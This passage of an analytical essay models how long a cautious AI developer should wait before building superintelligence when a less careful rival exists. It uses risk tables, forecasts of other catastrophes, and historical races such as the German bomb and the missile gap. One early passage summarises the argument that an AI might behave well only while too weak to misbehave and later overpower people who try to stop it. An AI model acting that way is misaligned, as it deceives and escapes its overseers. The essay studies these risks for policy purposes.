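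The gap at the crossing therefore depends on how hard the safety problem is. Suppose the cautious party can solve every version of the problem that the rival can, and some harder ones. The safety gap is then the probability that the problem is too hard for the rival but not for the cautious party. In the running example, there is a 70 percent chance that both would succeed, a 10 percent chance that only the cautious party would, and a 20 percent chance that neither would.

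In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's relative care is very valuable if the technical problems are difficult but within reach of its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks things look grim whichever company is in front.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a careful company using anything like current methods would fail to make a superintelligence safe almost as surely as a careless one would. They say developers don't design a modern AI's aims. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, and the resulting aims may match the developers' wishes in training but not once the system has new options. In their view, a superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to leave people the resources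 they need. Developers can practice on weaker systems, but the first real test would come when the system could already defeat attempts to stop it, so nobody could correct a failure.

Others, such as the AI Futures Project with its proposed risk caps, think precautions can remove much of the danger. The underlying question is whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If capabilities grow in small enough steps, each generation of AI can help test the next, and developers can correct many mistakes before one is fatal. If capabilities jump suddenly, or if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with misbehaving, those lessons may fail when they matter most. METR's reviews can't settle the question because they concern systems below the dangerous level.

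The table shows what each view implies for the running example. The rival rate is 0.05 a year in every row, and only the starting risks differ.

| View of the problem | Both would succeed | Only the cautious party would | Neither would | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always fatal | 1% | 0% | 99% | 11 years |
| Running example | 70% | 10% | 20% | 6.4 years |
| Care makes most of the difference | 50% | 40% | 10% | None |
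| Little danger for anyone | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.9 years |

If nearly every crossing is fatal, the rival adds nothing to the cost of waiting on the first day, because going first would be just as deadly. The rival is still a disaster for the world, since it may end a wait that would have made the technology safe. In the example, the total chance of a good outcome is 39 percent with the rival and 95 percent if someone stops it. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's aim of halting everyone. They are also much more pessimistic about safety research than the example, which assumes a 10 percent yearly improvement. At 2 percent a year, the best wait is about 17 years, and the chance of a good outcome is only 13 percent.

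If the risk depends mostly on the developer's care, the cautious party starts with a 10 percent risk and the rival with a 50 percent risk. Safety work then raises the chance of a good crossing by 1.1 percent in the first year, but the rival term is 2.2 percent, so the party should cross at once. Waiting would be better only if the rival took more than about 44 years on average to cross. The belief that careful developers greatly reduce the risk therefore gives the strongest support for hurrying, provided that hurrying doesn't make them less careful.

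Someone who finds these two views equally likely would put the risks at about 55 and 75 percent. The best wait is then almost eight years, because safety work can reduce most of the added danger. But if extra time wouldn't help in the case where nearly every crossing is fatal, the choice of date makes almost no difference in that case. The best date then depends on the other view, and the party should again cross at once. Anyone who argues for a long pause on the grounds that the problem is very hard therefore needs some reason to think more time would help solve it.

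### What narrows or widens the gap

If the rival copies the leader's safety methods, the safety gap between them narrows and the leader's best wait gets longer. Amodei has long wanted Anthropic to influence its competitors this way. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints, he calls the strategy a "race to the top" and says it works much better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. But if the strategy succeeds, it also matters less whether Anthropic arrives first.

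The evidence for such an influence is mixed. Meta has published a more detailed safety framework and risen from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

Better safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to use a technology that could harm both. In each period, a state can wait to learn more, use a version it understands well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. Making the powerful version somewhat safer can tempt a state to use it instead of the less powerful one, and the total risk may rise. Past a certain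 level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. That level is lower between bitter enemies, because they are more willing to use the dangerous version anyway.

In the model, a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, waits unless it catches up, because cutting corners would gain it too little. A very hostile state that is fairly close behind is the most dangerous, since it can still win but only by taking a large risk. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. So if a hostile rival is expected to end up just behind as the leader advances, it may become less safe than its current safety record suggests.

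A leader that hurries because of a rival narrows the safety gap by raising its own risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a reckless follower may push the leader to take more risk too. Anthropic similarly argues that if Chinese AI companies are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate. Suppose the cautious party in the running example skips some precautions to stay in front, and its risk rises from 20 to 26 percent. Its risk is then only 4 percentage points lower than the rival's, instead of 10. The estimate should use the risk the cautious party would take at launch, under the pressure it would face then.

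A follower can also learn from the leader's failures, as long as they are not catastrophic. An accident during testing may reveal a weakness that the follower shares, and the follower may learn what to fix from a published investigation. If the leader hides its accidents, the follower remains more dangerous than it would otherwise be. If the leader builds the technology without a catastrophe, the follower can also see which precautions were enough.

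In Gan's simulation, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. This is an assumption, because nobody has measured how quickly a follower learns. A year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of the leader's systems at a given capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been, and the danger of the follower's to 60 percent. After two years the figures are 13 and 36 percent. The follower's systems are therefore 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader's after one year and 2.8 times as dangerous after two. If the follower could copy every safety lesson, this difference would disappear, so the simulation's results on how dangerous a racing follower would be depend partly on the assumed rate.

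### Who would use success worse

Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI because the country that builds the most advanced systems will shape the rules for using them. The need for people to carry out surveillance and repression has always limited authoritarian governments, and AI could remove that limit. The company points to the Chinese government's use of facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and to the Chinese military's purchases of commercial AI. It adds that if a Chinese company had first built a model like Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to its ability to find and exploit software flaws.

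This evidence justifies some discount on the value of a Chinese success. Its size depends on how likely China is to misuse the technology and how long the misuse would last, compared with the leader. A democratic government might also abuse AI, or its companies might lose control over how others use it. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses and then gradually reversed course. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, but Amodei later conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children.

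Counting the cautious party's abuses as well as the rival's can noticeably change the best wait. Suppose 20 percent of the rival's safe crossings would lead to a lasting dictatorship as bad as a catastrophe, and 5 percent of the cautious party's would. Counting only the rival's abuses gives a best wait of 2.7 years, and counting both gives 3.4 years.

A second objection is that the argument assumes somebody stays in control. If building the technology is almost always fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it hardly matters who would have used a success better. If the rival has a 1 percent chance of success, the value of letting it go first falls by only 1 percentage point even if that success would be worthless.

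Anthropic rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If so, building the technology first in America wouldn't by itself stop a Chinese developer from building it too, and being first is worth much less than if it ended the competition. A state that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack to prevent it, so a race for such an advantage could make war more likely.

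### Discounting developers' ratings of themselves

Every developer is inclined to think of itself as the careful one, because it knows its own precautions in detail and sees its rivals' mostly from outside. The belief also makes it easier to justify continuing. If five companies each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong, and an outsider can't tell from the claims alone which one, if any, is right.

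In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Mowshowitz reports that Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research, its retreat from promises to slow down unilaterally, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied by listing actions that had lost the company money or influence, such as supporting California's SB 53, filtering dangerous biology requests aggressively and delaying Mythos. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters better but said he was proud of the overall record. Mowshowitz agrees that the losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice.

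Acts that cost a company money are better evidence of its caution than statements, to the extent that a careful company is more likely to take them than a careless one. Suppose each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of being the most careful. If the most careful company would delay a profitable model with a probability of 60 percent, and any other company with a probability of 15 percent, then a delay multiplies a company's odds of being the most careful by four, which raises its chance to 50 percent. Support for export controls should count for less than a delay, because a careless company might also want to restrict its competitors.

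An outsider can apply the same skepticism to the numbers. Suppose a developer puts its own risk at 10 percent and its rival's at 50 percent, and the rival says the reverse. Without other evidence, the outsider should average the two claims and put both risks at 30 percent. If independent ratings and costly acts support about a quarter of the developer's claimed 40-point difference, the estimates become 25 percent for the developer and 35 percent for the rival. With a rival rate of 0.05 a year, the developer should go ahead at once under its own figures but wait about seven years under the corrected ones.

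How far an analyst can rely on an independent assessment depends on who chose the assessors, what they could see and whether the company could block publication. Anthropic had a veto over METR's October review. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only nonpublic information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so.

If a leading American company pauses alone, its closest rivals are other leading American companies with broadly similar precautions, so a gap of 0 to 5 percentage points seems reasonable. If the American government halts all its companies, the rival would be Chinese, and 0 to 20 points is a better range. Chinese models are tested less well and are easier to misuse, which supports a larger gap, but Chinese regulation, the spread of safety methods and doubts about everyone's precautions support a smaller one. Both ranges are judgments, and someone who agrees with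 Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a number near zero.

If a rival is only slightly less safe, waiting can be the better choice even when the rival is likely to cross soon. Suppose a domestic rival would cross in two years on average, and its risk always stays one-tenth higher than the cautious party's. On the first day the rival term is 1.25 percent a year, half of what safety work gains, so the cautious party should keep waiting even though the rival will probably cross first. For a Chinese rival with a rate of 0.05 a year and a constant risk, the best wait is 10 years if the gap is 0 points and 3.6 years if it is 20.

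## Comparing the rival with natural and other human-made dangers

Estimates of the rival rate and the safety gap make it possible to compare the rival with everything else that could go wrong during a wait. The running example uses Binder's illustrative figure of 0.1 percent a year for the background hazard, r. Published estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and engineered pandemics suggest that this figure is somewhat high.

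### The other dangers as yearly rates

Only the risk of natural extinction has a firm upper limit. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from 200,000 years of human survival that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 87,000. They say no such guarantee is possible for dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war.

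Estimates for human-made dangers are therefore judgments. In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his own estimate for each of the main dangers over the next hundred years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median forecasts beside Ord's. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) later surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear war alone, and the median participant spent nine hours on the survey. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, according to PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace*.

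These forecasts cover different periods, so comparing them requires yearly rates. If P is the chance over N years and the rate is constant, the yearly chance is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/N).

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* applies this formula to the tournament, with N equal to 78 for the years 2023 to 2100. A 4 percent chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 becomes 1 − 0.96^(1/78), or 0.052 percent a year. For chances this small, dividing the total chance by the number of years gives nearly the same answer.

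| Danger | What counts | Who estimated it | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | Extinction | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | – | Probably below 0.0011% |
| Nuclear war | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 0.1% in 100 years | 0.001% |
| Nuclear war | Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.00095% |
| Nuclear war | Over 10% of people die | Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% by 2100 | 0.052% |
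| Nuclear war | Over 10 million people die | Nuclear experts, 2024 | 5% by 2045 | 0.26% |
| Engineered pandemic | Existential catastrophe | Ord | 3.3% in 100 years | 0.034% |
| Engineered pandemic | Extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.00013% |
| Engineered pandemic | Over 10% of people die | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.8% by 2100 | 0.010% |
| Rival, running example | Loss of a good outcome | – | – | 0.6% at the start |

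The estimates depend as much on how catastrophe is defined as on who is forecasting. Ten million deaths would be about 0.12 percent of the world's population, so the nuclear experts' estimate of 0.26 percent a year mostly covers wars that humanity would survive. Ord's existential catastrophes include extinction, collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia. In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors.

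Definitions probably can't explain the whole disagreement about engineered pandemics, where Ord's rate is about 260 times the superforecasters'. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that critics have called Ord's figure too high and that other researchers judged the risk extremely low. The superforecasters' figure is also weakly supported, because participants answered these questions only in a short survey, without the usual debate. The main tournament left the questions out because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

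The estimates for nuclear extinction agree much more closely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that the chance of nuclear war has risen since his book because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race, but that he knows of no scientifically established way for a war with current arsenals to kill everyone. Even if his original estimate was ten times too low, correcting it would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk.

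### What belongs in the background hazard

Ord's estimates for everything except AI add up to roughly a 9 percent chance over a century, or about 0.09 percent a year, which is very close to Binder's 0.1 percent. The total must exclude AI because AI is the crossing itself in the example. Nearly 60 percent of the total comes from two vague categories: unforeseen human-made dangers (1 in 30) and a group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias (1 in 50).

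The superforecasters' estimates are much lower. Their forecasts for nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to a 0.09 percent chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.001 percent a year. They forecast a 1 percent chance of extinction from all causes and 0.38 percent from AI. Subtracting AI leaves about 0.008 percent a year, although medians of separate questions don't subtract exactly. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the experts' median for all causes, including AI, as 6 percent by 2100, or 0.08 percent a year.

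For extinction, a reasonable range for r is therefore 0.001 to 0.1 percent a year, with 0.01 percent as a middle value. The running example uses 0.1 percent, the top of the range, which gives the background dangers more weight relative to the rival.

Lesser catastrophes should count for less, because survivors could still build the technology later. The superforecasters put the chance that something other than AI kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 7 percent, or 0.09 percent a year. If such a disaster lowered the eventual chance of a good outcome by a fifth, this risk would add about 0.02 percent a year to r. Anyone who counts these disasters at full weight must also count equally bad outcomes of a rival crossing.

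A danger counts as a cost of delay only to the extent that the new technology would end it. If a successful crossing ended only half the background danger, rather than all of it as in Binder's model, r would count for half as much.

Waiting could also raise r. Bostrom points out that AI just short of the dangerous level might make biological weapons easier to obtain or help start a major war. The background hazard during a pause that begins after such systems have spread would therefore be higher than today's.

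### Why the rival usually comes first

In the running example, the rival term starts at about 0.6 percent a year. That is about six times the background hazard of 0.1 percent and sixty times the middle value of 0.01 percent.

Being overtaken by the rival reduces the chance of a good outcome by an eighth (0.10 / 0.80). With r at 0.1 percent a year, the rival therefore reduces that chance as much as the other dangers do when its rate is 0.001 / 0.125, or 0.8 percent a year. At that rate, the rival would take 125 years on average to build the technology. With r at 0.01 percent, the two reductions are equal at a rival rate of 0.08 percent a year.

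A rival adds far more to the risk of delay than the other dangers do because it is much more likely. Extinction would remove the whole chance of a good outcome, while a rival finishing first would remove an eighth of it. But few people think extinction from other causes has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening next year, whereas a determined competitor could easily have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing in that time.

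If the rival doesn't improve, the term grows as the cautious party gets safer, because the gap widens.

| Cautious party's risk | Years of work needed | Yearly gain from safety work | Rival term | Break-even rival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 2.9 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.57% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.45% |
| 5% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 30 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.34% |

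For the first 6.4 years, until the best crossing date, the rival adds more risk to waiting than natural and other human-made dangers do, but the benefit of further safety work is larger still.

The ranking shows that the rival rate deserves more research than r. Lowering r from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 53 if there is no rival, but only from 6.4 years to 6.9 if the rival rate is 5 percent. Doubling that rival rate shortens the best wait to 2.6 years.

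### When the rival matters less

A worldwide halt could reduce the danger from a rival below the background dangers if governments enforced it very well. At the break-even rate of 0.8 percent a year, a rival has about a 4 percent chance of crossing within five years. Even the low end of the earlier range for a secret crossing under an agreement between the United States and China, 7 to 27 percent, is above that. If r is 0.01 percent, the halt would have to keep the five-year chance below 0.4 percent.

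The rival can also matter less than the background dangers when the leader's pause is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. If the whole United States stopped for three months and the closest foreign developer needed at least nine, the rival rate during the pause might be close to zero. The rival is the smaller danger only if its rate is below the break-even rate of about 1 in 1,500 a month. The rate in the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of arrival spread over four months, is about 19 times higher than that. But over three months the background adds only about 0.02 percentage points of risk, while safety work removes about half a point, so a short pause is worthwhile whichever danger is larger.

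A small safety gap has the same effect. At a rival rate of 5 percent a year, the rival term falls below a background hazard of 0.1 percent when the gap is under 1.6 percentage points. A rival that copies safety methods can narrow the gap to that level gradually. If its risk is always one and a half times the cautious party's, the rival term falls below the background once the cautious party's risk is under about 4 percent.

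The rival also matters less when closure is weak, because going first achieves less if others will follow anyway. If nobody else crosses after a safe rival crossing, the rival term on the first day is smaller than the background hazard when closure is below about 64 percent, and the rival stops being a reason against waiting at 58 percent. If the cautious party would cross even after a safe rival crossing, the rival term remains larger than the background hazard until closure falls to about 12 percent.

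### Counting the people now alive

For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the largest loss from waiting may be deaths from ordinary causes. Bostrom assumes that these people have 40 years left on average, which gives a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. He supposes that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year. Waiting therefore adds about 2.4 percentage points to the annual risk of death, four times the rival term in the example. With the same safety gap, the rival's rate would have to be nearly 20 percent a year to matter as much.

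On these assumptions, launching at once gives people now alive more expected years of life than never launching, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. Waiting for a safer launch can still be better than either. For a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom finds a best wait of about eight months. Adding the example's rival to his equation reduces that wait to zero. If people value later years less, at a discount rate of 3 percent, his best wait is 2.6 years, and the rival cuts it to about eight months. The rival shortens the wait in both cases, even though ordinary death adds more to the expected loss from waiting.

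The average also hides large differences between people. The yearly risk of death is about 1.7 percent for someone with 60 years left, but about 10 percent for someone with ten years left, for whom the risk from the rival is small by comparison. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and people whose lives are going badly should generally prefer an earlier launch.

For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, ordinary death doesn't count, because each generation replaces the last. Many people hold a view somewhere in between. If the future of humanity after today's population matters three times as much as the people now alive, the loss from ordinary death is a quarter of 2.4 percent, or 0.6 percent a year, which equals the loss from the rival. If the future matters more than that, the rival causes the largest loss in the example.

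### Solid numbers and guesses

One objection is that this ranking compares small, well-supported numbers with large ones that have almost no support. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the general case against using such forecasts. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that we can't infer much about rare, extreme disasters from data on small ones, or about future AI from data on today's AI. The objection applies fully to the rival term, because that term depends on the transition risks of two developers who haven't yet built the technology.

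Most of the background hazard is also estimated by judgment. The fossil record constrains only the estimate of natural extinction risk, which accounts for about a thousandth of Ord's total without AI. Even for that risk, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning that the constraint ignores how a natural disaster might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. In the tournament, 10 of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at exactly zero.

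The danger ranked first also tends to be overestimated. Suppose two dangers are equally large, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Three times out of four, the highest estimate will be ten times too high. The less certain an estimate is, the more easily an error can put it first, and the rival term is very uncertain. An analyst should therefore be more skeptical of a large rival term than of a small one.

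Using the same people's estimates on both sides gives a partial check. The superforecasters gave AI a much lower risk than the running example does. They put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1 percent, assuming that AI able to replace human labor arrives by 2070. Suppose that the cautious party's risk is then 0.8 percent and the rival's is 1.2 percent. With a rival rate of 5 percent a year, the rival term is 0.02 percent a year, compared with 0.001 to 0.008 percent for the superforecasters' other dangers. The rival term is still the largest, and the best wait is about six to seven years, nearly the same as before, because dividing all the risks by a similar factor lowers the stakes but hardly changes the date.

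This check doesn't test the assumed rival rate or the assumed ratio between the two developers' risks. The forecasts are also old, since the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, the ranking depends on believing that a rival is fairly likely to build the technology and would be noticeably less safe, not on believing that AI is extremely dangerous. Leaving the rival out because its numbers are poor would amount to setting one of them at zero, which is much harder to defend than a wide range.

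### Using ranges instead of a single product

Multiplying one best guess for the rival rate by one best guess for the gap hides how uncertain both are, so it is better to start with low, middle and high values for each. For a foreign rival, these might be 1, 5 and 30 percent a year for the rate, and 0, 10 and 20 percentage points for the gap. The table shows the rival term on the first day.

| Rival rate per year | Gap of 0 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points |
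|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 5% | 0 | 0.6% | 1.25% |
| 30% | 0 | 3.75% | 7.5% |

Suppose each middle value has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each low or high value 25 percent. If the rate and the gap are independent, the rival term has a 75 percent chance of exceeding the background hazard of 0.1 percent and a 19 percent chance of being large enough to justify crossing at once. The rival term averages 1.3 percent a year, about twice the 0.6 percent from the middle values, because the high cases raise the average.

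If the fastest rivals are also the most careless, perhaps because skipping precautions saves time, the average is higher still. It is 2.2 percent if low values always occur with low, middle with middle, and high with high.

The correct way to find the best date is to calculate the chance of a good outcome for each possible date under each rival rate, and then average the results. With a 10-point gap on the first day and a rival that doesn't improve, the best wait is about 6.4 years, which gives an 81.9 percent chance of a good outcome. The average rival rate, about 10 percent a year in this example, is a poor guide because it would suggest a wait of only 2.5 years, which gives 81.4 percent. Crossing at once gives 80 percent. The longer wait is better because a fast rival will probably have crossed within the first few years, so the later years of waiting matter mostly when the rival is slow.

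Uncertainty about the gap doesn't change this date, because only the average gap matters if the rate and the gap are independent and the party fixes its date in advance. Uncertainty about the rate matters more. If the party could learn the true rate at the start, it would wait about 17 years for the slowest rival, 6.4 years for the middle one and not at all for the fastest. Its average chance of a good outcome would be 84.5 percent. Knowing the rate would add 2.6 percentage points, more than the 1.9 points gained by choosing the best date without knowing it.

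## When the rival is imagined or created by the race

The argument "if we wait, someone worse will do it" depends on both what a rival can do and what it plans to do. A country may be able to build a dangerous technology but have no intention of doing so, or may intend to only because somebody else is building it. In either case, an estimate of the rival rate based only on the rival's laboratories and factories will be too high. The United States made this mistake at least twice in the twentieth century.

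### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. In September 1939 the German army's weapons office took over uranium research and released drafted physicists to work on it, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts. According to HistoryNet, Germany began this research two years before the United States, and it quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material used in reactors, after the Allies attacked the plant.

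But in late 1941 the weapons office concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency, according to the historian Mark Walker. The German and American projects had similar results up to the summer of 1942. After that, the United States built huge factories and a weapons laboratory, while Germany continued small-scale research.

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates Germany's decision against a full-scale program to June 1942 and gives three reasons for it. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long. Other weapons needed the same workers and materials. And the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Historians still disagree about why Germany failed, as Wellerstein (2016) points out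 in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, but very few think its physicists held back on purpose. One reason Wellerstein gives is that the Germans feared an Allied bomb less than the Allies feared a German one.

The Allies took more than two years to find out whether Germany was close to having an atomic bomb. American scientists tried to gather intelligence themselves in 1942 but learned little, according to Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013). In 1943, when American intelligence still believed that Germany was well ahead, the government put Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, in charge of the intelligence effort. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who followed the Allied armies with a team of investigators, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

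Britain may have had good evidence much earlier. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, says a Norwegian informant had reported by the summer of 1942 that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, a research institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. That suggested Germany was running experiments rather than a large weapons project, but the British didn't share the information.

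Goudsmit's finding did not stop the American project, whose purpose had gradually changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan. Many of the scientists didn't know about the change. In *Always the Target*, by the research institute IEER, the chemist Glenn Seaborg recalls believing, until Germany surrendered, that it would be the target.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, according to Holdren in *Retrospective*. In March 1944 Rotblat had heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, but he stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, he said in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain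 on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat later described in *Rotblat Account* why others with moral concerns had stayed. Most often they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues had no such concerns and were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so his departure couldn't prompt anyone else to reconsider.

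### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. American analysts feared that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most American bombers on the ground. Belfield draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force. In the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade.

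In 1961 Ellsberg learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The official intelligence estimate that September put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, still far below earlier forecasts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the earlier overestimates by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

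Ellsberg thought the small number mattered most as evidence of Soviet intentions. Those years were the Soviet Union's only chance to gain the ability to disarm the United States, and it had chosen not to build many more missiles, though it could have. The analysts had assumed that a hostile government would build everything it could.

The Army and Navy had doubted the missile gap in the 1950s, but their doubts had little influence. The United States continued its buildup even after correcting the estimate, and went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There had been a similar scare over bombers in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to over 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 of its M-4, the main bomber behind the scare.

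Belfield thinks it plausible that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and that the missile gap brought intercontinental missiles forward by about five years. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The United States might have built the bomb to use against Japan even without a German threat, and it already had a missile program before Sputnik.

The secret Soviet biological weapons program may be a third case. Belfield says that the Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 convention partly because it assumed that the United States would too, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. This motive is harder to establish, because the Soviet program had a large bureaucracy that stood to gain from its growth and may have used the supposed American threat partly as an excuse.

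### Mistakes in both directions

In the two main cases, the Americans misjudged what the rival intended to do, then carried on after learning the truth. Better intelligence could have prevented the first mistake, but avoiding the second would have required someone with the authority and a reason to stop the project.

Commenters on Belfield's essay objected that it relies on hindsight. In 1940 nobody could safely assume that Hitler would not get a bomb, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. They also pointed out that Belfield's main cases were both overestimates. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, and doesn't claim that overestimates are more common than underestimates.

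The first Soviet atomic bomb, which surprised American intelligence in 1949, is a clear example of an underestimate. Houghton explains that the United States dismantled much of its wartime intelligence organization and had very little information from inside the Soviet Union. Analysts extrapolated from the American and German projects instead. Since they expected a Soviet bomb to be years away, nobody hurried to rebuild the organization that might have corrected them.

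We can weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way as the risk that a rival signs an agreement in bad faith. Suppose the cautious party in the running example doesn't know whether it has no rival or one that would cross at a rate of 0.5 a year. Crossing at once is better than planning a 30-year wait only if the rival is more than about 61 percent likely to exist. If the rival is 50 percent likely to exist, planning the wait gives an 83 percent chance of a good outcome, and learning at the start whether the rival exists would raise that to 88 percent.

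As with a secret program, the limit is much lower for a more dangerous rival, falling to about 24 percent if the rival's transition risk is 70 percent instead of 30. This supports the commenters' point about Hitler. A fairly small chance of a very dangerous rival can justify starting a project, but those running it should be ready to stop when the chance falls.

### Races that create their own rivals

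Even a real rival may get much of its speed from methods the leader supplies, as earlier sections described for AI. Days after bombing Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet Union quickly translated it. According to Wellerstein, the translators read it closely. The second American edition left out a sentence about a problem that had nearly kept the plutonium reactors from operating, but the Russian version included the sentence, even though it mainly followed that edition.

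A leading developer also signals that the technology is worth having. In 1942 Heisenberg won support for German uranium research partly by arguing that the Americans were probably doing the same work. The Soviet Union had a small bomb project during the war, but two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin set up a powerful committee to speed it up. Secrecy can be a signal too. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

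Followers can provoke leaders in the same way. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call and many Americans demanded a faster race (Goldstein and Salib, 2025, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*).

A simple model shows how much this feedback can matter. Suppose each of two rivals would work at speed a for its own reasons, and adds a fraction b of the other's speed because of what it copies and fears. If they are alike, both settle at the speed

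a / (1 − b).

If one developer stops, the other eventually slows to a, so the rival's rate during a wait is the rate observed during the race multiplied by 1 − b.

| Share of the other's speed added (b) | Rival rate while both race | Rival rate if the cautious party waits | Best wait in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 a year | 0.2 a year | None |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 years |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6.4 years |

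An analyst who used the rate observed during the race would recommend crossing at once in all three cases. But nobody has measured b for AI, and the rival doesn't slow down immediately. It keeps what it has already learned, and it can't react to a stop it doesn't know about. The fraction could be negative if the rival sees the pause as a chance to take the lead.

China's progress in AI may depend on America's. In 2025 Astral Codex Ten described the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". China would accept models one to two years behind America's for about a decade and try to win by using them more widely in factories, robots and weapons. People in China also debate whether the country can pursue AI safety without losing to America, so visible American caution might strengthen the cautious side.

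### Is the race worth winning?

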